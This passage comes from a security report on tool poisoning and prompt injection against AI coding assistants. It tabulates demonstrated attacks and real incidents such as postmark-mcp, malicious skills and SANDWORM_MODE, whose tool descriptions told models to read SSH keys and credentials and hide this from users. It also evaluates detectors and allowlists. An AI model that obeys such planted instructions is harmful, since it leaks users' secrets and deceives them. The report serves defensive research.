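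Responsibility is harder to assign when the user has installed a malicious tool. The Model Context Protocol's documentation and Anthropic's advice to users both rely partly on users trusting the server that provides the tool. On this view, a developer whose code leaks through a malicious tool was wrong to trust its author, much like someone who installs a malicious program.

Researchers argue that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires trust too early. In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits calls tool poisoning "line jumping" because a tool's description reaches the model before the user has approved any call. The firm concludes that this "fundamentally undermines MCP's core security principles". Invariant Labs also considers the protocol's reliance on descriptions a fundamental flaw, and wants changes to the protocol, the servers and the clients.

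Forever Security places more of the responsibility on users. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It compares this to a browser displaying a fraudulent page, and tells companies that use these agents that the risk is "yours to manage".

A separate report by Unit 42 reaches a similar conclusion. Its researchers attached social media posts to a request for data-analysis code, and instructions in one post led an unnamed assistant to add a backdoor to the program it wrote. The backdoor would have fetched commands from an attacker's server and run them. Unit 42 asked developers to adopt standard security practices, but told users that "you are the ultimate safeguard".

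Techzine blamed the GitLab case on poor input checking and thought it had little to do with AI. That fairly describes the image loading, which GitLab could stop with a conventional web fix, but not the prompt injection, because no known check reliably separates instructions from data.

The argument from trust is weakest in the Cursor case. The user agreed to add two numbers in a dialog that concealed the private key, so they cannot be said to have agreed to send the key. A vendor can reasonably hold users responsible for an approval only if the client shows them what they are approving. Trust in a tool's author is also irrelevant in the Sentry case, because the author was honest and a stranger supplied the text.

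Forever Security's claim that there is nothing to patch is also too strong. A client could prompt the user for approval before following an instruction file for the first time, as Claude Code already does with MCP servers listed in someone else's project. Some users would approve the file without reading it, but they would at least know it was there.

The argument that users are responsible is most convincing for tools that need to receive code, such as a remote formatter, because no client can tell whether the operator keeps a copy. The developer or the developer's employer usually has to decide whether to trust that operator.

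The main demonstrations, by route:

| Route | Product and date | What the researchers reached | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument of a malicious tool | Cursor, April 2025 | A private SSH key and a configuration file that typically holds credentials | Invariant Labs reports none |
| Changed argument of a trusted tool | Cursor, April 2025 | The user's emails | Invariant Labs reports none |
| Automatically loaded image | GitLab Duo, February 2025 | Code changes in a private project | Fixed by May 2025; outside images blocked |
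| Automatically loaded image | GitHub Copilot Chat, June 2025 | A private security report and the results of a search for cloud keys | Fixed by 14 August 2025; all images turned off |
| Name lookup by an approved command | Claude Code, 2025 | Contents of local files | Fixed in version 1.0.4 |
| Text requested by a server | Unnamed coding assistant | Hidden output and a file written to disk, but no new data sent out | Unit 42 reports none from the vendor; protocol later deprecated sampling |
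| Program written by the model | Unnamed coding assistant | A backdoor in the user's new program | Unit 42 advises users to review code before running it |
| Command in an honest tool's result | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with Sentry, June 2026 | Execution of a test command | Sentry added a content filter; the underlying weakness remains |
| Planted instruction file | Codex and Claude Code, October 2026 | Execution of a malicious package on Codex, with possible theft of a login token | Forever Security expects no patch |

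## Malicious tools and incidents found in use

Researchers staged almost all of the attacks described so far, using their own accounts and data. Evidence of real attacks comes from surveys of publicly available tools and from incidents in which somebody found a tool stealing data. The surveys are easy to misread because the share of servers they call "risky" can include tools whose descriptions merely contain wording that resembles an instruction to the model, legitimate tools with a flaw that an outsider could exploit, and tools built to steal. Proving that a tool was built to steal requires evidence of what it does.

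### Surveys of public MCP servers

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers with a general code analyser and a scanner made for MCP. It reported ordinary software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 104 servers. If 5.5% of all servers really carried malicious instructions, a developer who installed ten at random would have a 43% chance of installing at least one that did.

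In *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, independent researcher Lusk (2026) scanned 1,139 servers and flagged seven for suspicious descriptions or parameters. After checking the seven by hand, Lusk confirmed none as poisoned. Two were security tools that quoted a well-known attack phrase because they search for it, and another was a test file for a poisoning defence.

Lusk found no poisoned servers among 1,139, whereas the rate Hasan and colleagues reported would predict about 63. Both samples were open-source projects, so the difference probably comes mostly from what each scanner counts as poisoning. If Lusk's rules caught every malicious description, his result would suggest a true rate below about 0.3%. But the rules match known patterns and would probably miss descriptions that read like ordinary documentation, such as those in the ContextLeak experiment.

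Other surveys also show how much automated counts can shrink when checked. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of them as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities across 19,000 code repositories, and a second agent kept just over 15,000 of them. The company then gave a random 2,287 to an agent built on a different model, which accepted only 438.

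Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, tested whether the flaws they found could be exploited. Their system, SCAN-MCP, traces how data moves through a tool's source code. A language model proposes ways to misuse one tool or a chain of up to four, and fixed rules discard implausible proposals. The system produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. The researchers tried all 150 reports about 100 of these servers on isolated machines, and the predicted effect occurred in 124 cases (83%).

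Zha and colleagues assumed that no server was malicious, so their results measure flaws in legitimate servers, not how many servers are malicious. Such flaws can still expose code. In one confirmed case, a browser-control server let an agent open an attacker's web page, click the upload button and upload a private file from the user's machine. Each step was a normal use of the browser. The server's maker at first considered the report out of scope, but fixed the problem about two weeks later.

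*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of the live internet servers the researchers tested did not use OAuth, a standard method of controlling access. Lacking OAuth makes a server easier for strangers to misuse, but it is not a sign that the server's owner is stealing from users.

### Thefts by a tool's own program

In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. The package, postmark-mcp, let assistants send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi, its developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities,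 also lists the package as malicious from that version.

The tool's code carried out this theft without the model's involvement. The model filled in the recipient and the message as the user wanted, and the code added the hidden recipient after it received the call, so the client's trace would have looked normal. Comparing the tool's description with an earlier version would not have revealed the theft either, because the developer had changed only the code. The evidence was in the email logs, where Koi advised users to look for the extra recipient.

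The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. But Paubox, an email company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. That is slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week, and it includes downloads of harmless versions.

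Koi also reported the incident most similar to the theft of the discount function. In January 2026, it described two extensions for the VS Code editor that worked as AI coding assistants while secretly sending developers' code to servers in China. To suggest completions, they sent about 20 lines around the cursor, which is normal for such a product. They also sent the full contents of every file the developer opened, and every edit. The operator could remotely make the extensions collect up to 50 more files from a project.

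According to The Hacker News (2026), the two extensions had 1,340,869 and 151,751 installs and were still available in the official marketplace when the story appeared. One developer can account for several installs, and Koi does not report how much code the servers received.

Here too, an ordinary program copied the code, so no model had to follow malicious instructions. If the developer opened the file containing the discount function, the extension would have sent the whole file, including the password, even if the developer had asked a different assistant for the tests. The case shows that somebody wanted developers' code in bulk and that useful answers can hide the theft, but it is not evidence about how readily a model follows a malicious tool description.

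### Malicious skills

Agent skills are another kind of add-on. A skill is a folder that contains written instructions for the assistant and often scripts, which run on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. A malicious author can put the theft in a script, as with postmark-mcp, or write instructions that lead the model to carry it out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. Automated checks of the skills' text and code flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each for up to a minute in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its file access and network traffic. Of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them. The registries have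 since removed or delisted all 157.

Most of these attackers relied on programs. In 110 of the skills, the attack downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the assistant's instructions. Only 16 skills tried to override the instructions without running outside code, and eight did both. The two methods are not fully separate, because an assistant may run a malicious script after reading an instruction to do so. In one case, somebody copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines that made the assistant run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files.

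An email skill in the same collection relied only on instructions to the assistant, which told it to add the attacker as a hidden recipient and not to mention this to the user. The result would be much the same as with postmark-mcp, except that the extra recipient would appear in the arguments of the assistant's email call. Liu and colleagues do not identify anyone whose email was copied this way.

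Another skill routed the assistant's model requests through the attacker's server. Because the client sends the whole context with each request, the attacker would have received the discount function as soon as the developer pasted it. This attack works no matter how well the model resists prompt injection.

Liu and colleagues describe their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound, and their follow-up leaves the true number very uncertain. They reviewed a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 93.2% of this sample contained triggers that had not activated during the one-minute test. If all such skills were malicious, the total would be around 4,000. That seems too high, because they also describe most of the skills that misbehaved in the container but were not confirmed as malicious in manual review as harmless security or developer tools.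 The registries have also grown, with 12.6 times as many skills in a later count in 2026.

A few kinds of attack also dominate two later collections. *MalSkillBench* (Guo and Jia, 2026) includes 703 malicious skills found in the wild. One cryptocurrency-theft campaign dominated the sample, and two accounts published 81% of the skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) groups 82 skills with hidden functions by their main purpose. The largest group, with 34 skills, installed malware. A much smaller group intercepted every message the user sent, which would include any code pasted into the chat.

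### The closest match

In February 2026, the security firm Socket discovered a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, which used tool poisoning against coding assistants. The attackers published npm packages with names close to those of popular packages such as claude-code. If a developer installed one by mistake, the malware collected passwords and tokens, according to Raj's analysis for the security firm Endor Labs (*SANDWORM_MODE*, 2026). After a delay, it saved an MCP server to the developer's disk and added it to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants, alongside any servers the developer had chosen.

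Every tool description on this server contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, pass them to the tool as an argument, and not tell the user. Criminals were now using an attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated on Cursor ten months earlier.

It still falls short of the full scenario. The instructions asked for credentials, not source code. The server only saved what it received to a file on the victim's disk, and Raj found no code that sent this file anywhere. But SC Media, drawing on Socket's research, reports that the malware later sent these secrets out with the rest of the stolen data. Socket thought the attackers were probably still testing the malware. None of these accounts identifies a victim whose assistant obeyed the instructions.

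In October 2026, Forever Security found a malicious instruction file that a coding agent on a customer's machine had acted on. The incident only partly matches the attack this report covers, because the file was not a tool description and the agent tried to install a malicious package, not copy code.

| Case | What copied the data, or would have | Target | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
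| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | The tool's own program | Users' emails | How many people it affected |
| Two VS Code extensions, January 2026 | The extensions' own program | Developers' files and edits | How much code the servers received |
| Email skill, January 2026 | The model, following the skill's instructions | Users' emails | Whether it had any victims |
| SANDWORM_MODE's MCP server, February 2026 | The model, following tool descriptions | Keys and other credentials | Whether any assistant obeyed, and whether the data left the machine |
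| Instruction file, October 2026 | Malware that the agent tried to install | Possibly the user's login token | Whether the attacker obtained anything |

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a tool's description leading a model to silently copy a user's code. Attackers have written descriptions that could cause this, and they have separately stolen code with ordinary programs.

### What missing reports show

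The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such thefts do not happen. Suppose that each theft has a probability *p* of leading to a public report, independently of the others. The probability that *N* thefts produce no report at all is then

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that 100 thefts all went unreported would be 37%. With about 300 thefts, that chance would fall to 5%.

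The true value of *p* may well be low. The victim still has the original code and a good set of tests, so nothing appears to be missing. Huang and colleagues found that few clients keep complete logs, so most victims would be unable to check afterwards what had happened. If a thief uses the stolen password a month later, the company may discover the break-in without connecting it to a documentation tool.

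Even specialists can struggle to detect a known attack. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes the security company's attempt to detect SANDWORM_MODE after Socket had published the malware's methods. CrowdStrike investigated 14 behaviours, of which nine produced any usable signal and only two were reliable enough for customer alerts. The malware's activity looked much like normal work because legitimate assistants and build systems also run commands, change settings files and publish packages. Audit logs may also miss the copying. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) cites a test by the security firm Mitiga in which a skill sent out a whole codebase and left the audit log empty.

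The surveys also have gaps. Many of them examine published source code, but the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time without publishing anything. Remote servers can also disappear between checks. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of the confirmed servers were gone by the next measurement, about 72 hours later.

However, a large campaign is easier to discover when its thefts all rely on the same tool. A public server normally shows its description to every client that connects, so one suspicious researcher could expose the theft from all of its users. Koi's monitoring caught postmark-mcp because of one changed line. A widespread campaign with crude instructions would therefore probably have been discovered by now. A server aimed at a single company, or one with an innocent-sounding description, could more easily go unnoticed.

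Reports may also be few because thieves have simpler methods. A program that a thief gets onto a developer's machine can usually open the files directly, and it will do so every time. A model is less dependable, as the ContextLeak trial on Claude Code showed. The known incidents fit this explanation. Postmark-mcp and the VS Code extensions did their own copying, and the SANDWORM_MODE malware took most of its passwords and tokens without help from an assistant.

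This is a good reason to expect few such attacks through local tools, but it is less convincing for remote servers and for code that exists only in the conversation. An attacker with a program already in place may still prefer to use the assistant, because assistants routinely open files and one more is unlikely to attract attention. The SANDWORM_MODE attackers could already read their victims' files but still built a poisoned MCP server.

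## Tests of detectors that inspect tool descriptions and model internals

A poisoned tool description is text, so a registry, a client or a company's security team can check it with several kinds of detector before any code leaves the developer's machine. The detectors' published scores range from perfect to useless, depending mostly on which malicious descriptions the researchers used and which harmless texts they compared them with.

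Each test produces two rates. The detection rate is the share of malicious descriptions that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest ones that it flags. Neither means much alone, because a detector can get a perfect score on one of them by flagging everything or nothing.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors search for known patterns. Cisco's mcp-scanner, which checks MCP servers, includes rules for YARA, a pattern-matching tool. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), the scanner's ten sets of rules cover tool poisoning, credential harvesting and similar attacks. The scanner applies them to the descriptions and parameter schemas that a server advertises, and it needs no language model in this mode.

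A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of hand-written rules. PromptGuard, for example, is a small language model that Meta trained on a large collection of malicious inputs.

*PromptArmor* (2025) describes a method that asks an off-the-shelf, general-purpose language model whether a text contains injected instructions and then deletes the passages the model identifies. The model can also look for inconsistencies between the text and the user's task, but this is not possible when checking a tool's description at installation, because the user has not yet given a task.

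Two stages of Ant Group's MCPScan trace how data moves through a tool's source code, and a third uses a language model to label the tool's description as malicious, suspect or safe. If the operator of a remote server doesn't publish its code, only the description is available to check.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection by using the same weakness that makes it possible. The detector asks a language model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. The researchers trained this model to be more vulnerable to injection, so that even a weak instruction would distract it. In their own tests, the false-alarm rate was close to zero and the detector missed at most 7% of attacks.

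Other detectors inspect a model's internal state as it processes text. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, gave each text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the hidden state and the gradient from its middle layers. The hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the model. The gradient measures how the model's parameters would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely. The researchers then trained a small classifier on 200 examples to recognise the patterns that instructions produce. It was 99.60% accurate on the kind of text it was trained on and 96.90% accurate on the least similar kind.

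### Descriptions that read like documentation

Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious tools from their ContextLeak attack and 200 honest ones. The ranges below cover descriptions that targeted the user's request, the conversation history and the list of tools:

| Detector | Method | Honest tools flagged | Malicious tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Trained classifier | 1–2% | 99–100% |
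| DataSentinel | Secret key | 0–1% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | Language model as auditor | 0% | 97–100% |
| Ant MCPScan | Language model that labels descriptions | 1% | 100% |

The detectors had low false-alarm rates here only because they flagged almost nothing. For descriptions that targeted the user's request, PromptGuard flagged 2% of the benign tools and none of the malicious ones.

The researchers trained their attack to get the malicious tool selected and to obtain the user's text. They did not train it against these detectors, although they did require the descriptions to look professional. According to the researchers, the misses occurred because the detectors look for explicit malicious instructions, whereas these descriptions present the user's text as something the tool needs to work properly.

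DataSentinel, the clearest example of the problem, raises an alarm only when the text distracts a model from repeating the key. A description of what a tool needs gives the model nothing to do at that moment, so the model probably repeats the key. Two of DataSentinel's developers also worked on ContextLeak, so the detector is unlikely to have failed because the researchers were unfamiliar with it.

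The test of MCPScan covered only the stage that labels tool descriptions. The malicious tools' code was a harmless stub, so the two code-analysis stages had nothing to find. Code analysis might do better against a tool whose program sends its arguments to a suspicious address. It would help less with a remote documentation server, which has to receive arguments to do its job.

### Descriptions that add a logging call

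The Log-To-Leak attack is easier to recognise, at least for a person, because its descriptions openly tell the model to make an extra call. DataSentinel nevertheless marked all 100 of Hu and colleagues' malicious descriptions as safe, and GPT-4o, acting as an auditor, flagged 11%. GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one might do better, but an honest company might also write an instruction to log results for compliance.

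Wen and colleagues' detector flagged 91 of the 100 malicious descriptions and 136 of the 159 honest ones (85.5%). The gap is about five percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Ninety of the honest descriptions came from GitHub's own MCP server, and a developer who installed it would get warnings about 74 of them.

Hu and colleagues also measured how often the attack still succeeded with a defence in place, using GPT-4o with the GitHub server:

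| Defence | Attack success | Payload accuracy | Change in tasks completed from clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.64% | 94.80% | 0.00 points |
| Prompt sandwiching | 59.58% | 84.71% | −4.25 points |
| GPT-4o as auditor | 55.38% | 85.46% | −5.63 points |
| IPIGuard | 60.47% | 90.87% | −2.32 points |

The paper describes the auditor's 55.38% as the success rate among descriptions that the auditor allowed. It could instead be the rate across all descriptions, since blocking 11% of otherwise equally effective attacks would give almost the same figure (0.89 × 62.64% = 55.7%). If the paper's description is correct, the rate across all descriptions would be about 49%, but most of the original risk remains under either reading.

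Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, can work much better against other attacks. In *IPIGuard*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it with GPT-4o-mini against instructions planted in tool results, and it cut the strongest attack's success rate from 27.19% to 9.38%. Those instructions compete with the user's task, whereas the logging call comes after the task and does not conflict with it. A reminder of the task is therefore unlikely to make the model leave out the call.

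An and colleagues' defence, IPIGuard, makes the model plan its tool calls before it reads any outside data. The plan is a graph whose nodes are calls and whose arrows show which calls need another's result. The model marks any argument that is not yet available and fills it in as results arrive. During execution it may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything. If a result contains an instruction that calls for another action, the system lets the model make a pretend call and returns a fake result, so that the model treats the instruction as completed and returns to the user's task.

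In the developers' own tests with GPT-4o-mini, this kept the success rate of all four attacks below 1%. The instructions in those tests arrived in tool results, after planning. A poisoned description reaches the model earlier, because the planner receives the tool descriptions, which An and colleagues treat as reliable. The planner can therefore put the attacker's logging call into the plan, and the system will then carry it out.

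The exception for calls that only read information is also risky for code, because a documentation query or a web address can carry the discount function to an attacker. An and colleagues consider such calls safe because they do not change anything, and describe visits to a website chosen by the attacker as having no real-world impact.

Yuepeng Hu worked on both ContextLeak and Log-To-Leak, so the two sets of tests are not fully independent. But they use different attacks, and DataSentinel failed completely against both.

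### Why honest descriptions set off alarms

The detector that flagged 136 honest descriptions had been almost perfect in its developers' tests, probably because those tests used a different kind of honest text. Wen and colleagues used Wikipedia and news articles, and inserted instructions into them to make malicious examples. An instruction is out of place in an encyclopaedia article, so finding one there is good evidence of tampering, but honest tool descriptions normally contain many instructions. Since the detector recognises instructions, it may have worked as designed in both tests.

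Hu and colleagues make the same point about their results. An honest description of a database tool might say, for example, that the model must look up a customer's number before requesting an invoice. This instruction sets the order of calls and can require the model to use a second tool. It differs from a malicious instruction in its purpose and in who receives the data, but the wording may not reveal either.

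Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, trained models to separate malicious tool descriptions from honest ones and measured how much each word contributed to the classification. "Must", "should" and "will" made their main model more likely to classify a description as malicious, while "about", "get" and "details" made it less likely to. "Delete" and "execute" were not among the strongest signs of malice. The model could therefore flag an honest description because it is worded firmly, or miss a malicious one that is worded politely.

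*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports a similar mistake by another scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, which frequently interpreted ordinary abilities, such as access to files or processes, as evidence of compromise. That test concerned flaws in the code of 260 servers, not poisoned descriptions, but the same mistake could affect coding tools, which often need these abilities.

### False alarms when poisoned tools are rare

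False alarms matter more when few tools are malicious. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools, of which 50 are poisoned. The 50 is an assumption for the example, since the surveys of public servers do not give a reliable rate. If the registry used the detector of Wen and colleagues and its rates were the same as in Hu and colleagues' test, the results would be:

- The detector would flag 91% of the 50 poisoned tools, or about 46.
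- It would also flag 136/159 of the 9,950 honest tools, or about 8,511.
- The registry would have about 8,556 flagged tools to check, of which 0.5% would be poisoned.

In general, the share of flagged tools that are really poisoned is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of all tools that are poisoned, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Before the scan, a tool chosen at random had a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. After the detector flags it, the chance is still about 0.5%, so the warning tells the registry almost nothing.

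A lower false-alarm rate would change this a great deal. With the detection rate still at 91%, the figures would be:

| False-alarm rate | Tools flagged | Poisoned tools among them | Share of flagged tools that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 8,556 | 46 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1,041 | 46 | 4% |
| 1% | 145 | 46 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 55 | 46 | 82% |

A registry could check 145 tools by hand in a few days, but 8,556 would take months. A real registry might have even more to check. Zha and colleagues found 90,200 tools on the 10,121 servers they collected, and the detector would flag about 77,000 of them at the rates in the example.

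Most published tests are too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. If a detector flags none of 200 honest tools, its actual rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, it would flag about 150 of the 9,950 honest tools, three times the number of poisoned ones.

### Tracing a tool call back to its source

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that examines how much a tool's description influenced a particular tool call, rather than judging the description by its wording. The system uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others as it writes each new one.

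MindGuard turns these weights into a graph each time the model writes a tool call. The graph has a node for the user's request, one for each tool's description and one for the result of each earlier call. Arrows lead from these nodes to two others, one for the name of the tool the model chose and one for the arguments it wrote. To calculate the strength of each arrow, MindGuard removes tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning (called attention sinks), then squares the remaining weights and adds them up. Squaring prevents thousands of tiny, meaningless weights from adding up to a strong arrow.

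A call should depend mainly on the user's request and on the description of the tool being called. MindGuard therefore calculates a ratio for every other tool:

α = *w*(other tool) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool))

where *w* is the strength of the arrow. If α is above a chosen threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names the other tool as the source.

In the shadowing attack on Cursor, the description of an adding tool changed the recipient of an email. Suppose the arrows to the email's arguments had strengths of 0.30 from the user's request, 0.20 from the email tool and 0.48 from the adding tool. The ratio for the adding tool would be 0.48/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.96, which exceeds the strictest threshold the researchers report, 0.9. An adding tool should not influence an email. A scanner that read the descriptions might miss this influence, but the graph would show it even though the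 adding tool never ran.

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on four families of open models, using poisoned tools from MCPTox, a benchmark with the same lead author. Average precision was between 94% and 99% when the benign calls came from contexts with no poisoned description. When MindGuard detected an attack, it correctly identified the tool responsible at least 95% of the time. It added less than a second to each call and used no extra tokens.

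Average precision combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, across all possible thresholds. It depends on how common attacks are in the test, so scores of 94% to 99% do not mean that 94% to 99% of alarms would be correct in normal use. Between 10% and 62% of the calls in these tests were poisoned, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% of the tools in the registry example.

The rates at a fixed threshold are more useful. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and the threshold at 0.9, MindGuard detected 87.4% of poisoned calls and wrongly flagged 0.4% of calls from clean contexts. Among 10,000 calls of which 50 were poisoned, it would flag about 44 poisoned calls and 40 clean ones, so roughly half of its alarms would be correct. This is far better than the 0.5% in the registry example, although the attacks differed and these figures count calls instead of tools. At 500 calls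 a day, a developer would still get about two false alarms.

The researchers also ran a harder test, in which the honest calls came from contexts that contained a poisoned description the model had ignored. Average precision fell for every model, to between 81.6% for Mistral-7B and 98.1% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. Some of the false alarms may still be useful, because if MindGuard flags a harmless call but identifies a tool that really is poisoned, the developer learns which tool to remove.

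### What MindGuard's tests leave out

The tests exclude the most direct way to steal the discount function, which is for the assistant to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues class such calls as invalid because, they argue, ordinary permission systems can easily detect them. That is reasonable for a tool for adding numbers that suddenly requests access to private files, but less convincing for a documentation tool that the developer installed, approved and expects the assistant to use.

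The formula has the same gap. It treats the description of the called tool as a legitimate influence and puts it in the denominator. If the description of the attacker's documentation tool leads the model to include the function in its query to that tool, a stronger influence would make the ratio for every other tool smaller and the call look more normal. The detector would therefore probably miss the ContextLeak attack. It is less clear whether MindGuard would catch Log-To-Leak, where the instruction is in the description of one of the attacker's tools and the model calls another. The graph might show that influence, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

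MindGuard also needs to read the model's attention, which providers do not expose to customers, so a developer who uses Claude Code or Cursor with a commercial model can't run it. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for companies that host their own models, and also for organisations that run open ones. They tested models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models with whole codebases in their context.

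An attacker might also try to write a description that influences a call without drawing much of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because the description has to affect the model's decision and MindGuard combines signals from many layers. They acknowledge that their argument is not a proof and that attention does not strictly show cause. Subtler attacks in MCPTox lowered the ratio slightly, but MindGuard still detected them. The paper reports no test against an attacker who tried to evade MindGuard.

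MindGuard could still strengthen defences that rely on a trustworthy plan. One such system, CaMeL, tracks where each value in a tool call came from and can require, for example, that an email's recipient come from the user. It labels whatever the planning model writes as the user's, so if a poisoned description leads the model to write the attacker's address into the plan, the address passes the check. MindGuard's graph can show that the address came from another tool's description.

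### What scanning still catches

Scanning works best against attacks that resemble known ones. Mattsson and colleagues trained three classifiers on malicious tool descriptions from MCPTox and honest ones from well-known servers, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. All three classifiers correctly labelled every one of the 142 descriptions kept aside for the final test. In the same test, Cisco's YARA rules caught 10 of the 48 malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 94 honest ones.

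The perfect score warrants some caution because all the malicious descriptions came from one collection, MCPTox. The classifiers may have learned to recognize its style more than poisoning itself, and Mattsson and colleagues warn that they would struggle with descriptions that differed substantially from those in the collection. The descriptions were also all in English. But many criminals copy published attacks. The descriptions on the SANDWORM_MODE server contained plain instructions for the model to read SSH keys and other credentials, much like some cases in MCPTox, so a classifier of this kind would probably have flagged them.

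The timing of the scan also matters. Mattsson and colleagues built a program that checks a tool after the model has selected it and blocks the call if the description looks malicious. This could stop a call to the attacker's own tool. But in MCPTox, the poisoned tool never runs, and the harm comes through a trusted one. The program would check the trusted tool's description, find nothing wrong and allow the call. A client that scanned every description before loading it into the context would avoid this problem, as long as it rescanned any description that changed.

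Some scanners flag tools for their capabilities rather than for the instructions in their descriptions. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such scanner, mcp-sec-audit, flagged 367 of 491 MCPTox samples (74.7%). It flagged every sample that contained signs of a capability it recognised. An honest file tool shows the same signs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner separates honest tools from malicious ones. A list of capabilities can still help a developer decide what to install. For example, it could alert them to a documentation search tool that requests file access.

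A scan of tool descriptions also cannot find instructions that come from other sources. The attack collection in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* includes 2,068 sessions in which the malicious material came through files, web pages, stored memory or similar sources. The researchers left these out of their test of Cisco's scanner because there was no MCP server for it to inspect.

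## Tests of detection and blocking at tool calls and network traffic

A tool description that reads like honest documentation can pass a scanner, but the stolen code still has to leave in a tool call, a web request or a program. A check at that point does not need to recognise the malicious text. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email skill with two versions of its instructions, one to use a fixed template and the other to copy a password from the context. The code and parameters are the same in both, so inspecting them before installation cannot distinguish the two versions. Just before the call runs, however, the client has the actual arguments and the user's request, and it can block the call.

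Few defences operate on tool calls or network traffic. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) matched published defences to the parts of an MCP system they protect. It found that most protect individual tools, with gaps in protection for the application that runs the model, the network connection and the supply of tools.

### Blocking by destination

Lan and colleagues tested several defences against their attack, in which a web page told an agent to send a secret to the researchers' server. They ran the agent 30 times under each condition:

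| Defence | Runs with an attempted transfer | Runs in which a request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids following web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive words | 23.3% | 0% |
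| Entropy filter (blocks random-looking values) | 0% | 0% |
| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gave the clearest result, with the program around the model refusing its attempt to send the secret in every run. This outcome was almost certain, because the researchers chose an address plainly outside the four permitted domains. But it does confirm that an allowlist works without the model's cooperation, whereas the hardened system prompt still failed in 20 of 30 runs. A refused request also alerts the defender to the attempt and provides its time and destination.

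The results for the entropy filter and the word filter are not good evidence that content filters work. It is unclear why the model made no attempts when the entropy filter was on. The filter inspects a request that the model has already written, so turning it on should not change how often the model writes one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values under such monitoring, but they do not mention any message to the model in describing the filter. They interpret the word filter's 23.3% as the share of runs in which it found a sensitive word. If so, the requests in the other runs should have reached the server, but none did.

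The agent never contacted the server in the 120 control runs on clean pages, but those runs do not show how often an allowlist would interrupt legitimate work. The list could block a coding assistant several times a day when it needs a new package or an unfamiliar documentation site.

A destination check can block an attacker without stopping the user's task. Hao and Tan gave an agent an image containing the name of an attacker's channel on Microsoft Teams, and the agent posted to that channel in all five runs. When a hardened server checked destinations, the agent still posted a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker. Their broader results were mixed. Hardening the servers cut the attack success rate from 33.3% to 0% in an email workflow and from 75.0% to 50.0% in a cryptocurrency workflow, but the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0% in a document workflow. That increase could be chance,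 since there were so few runs.

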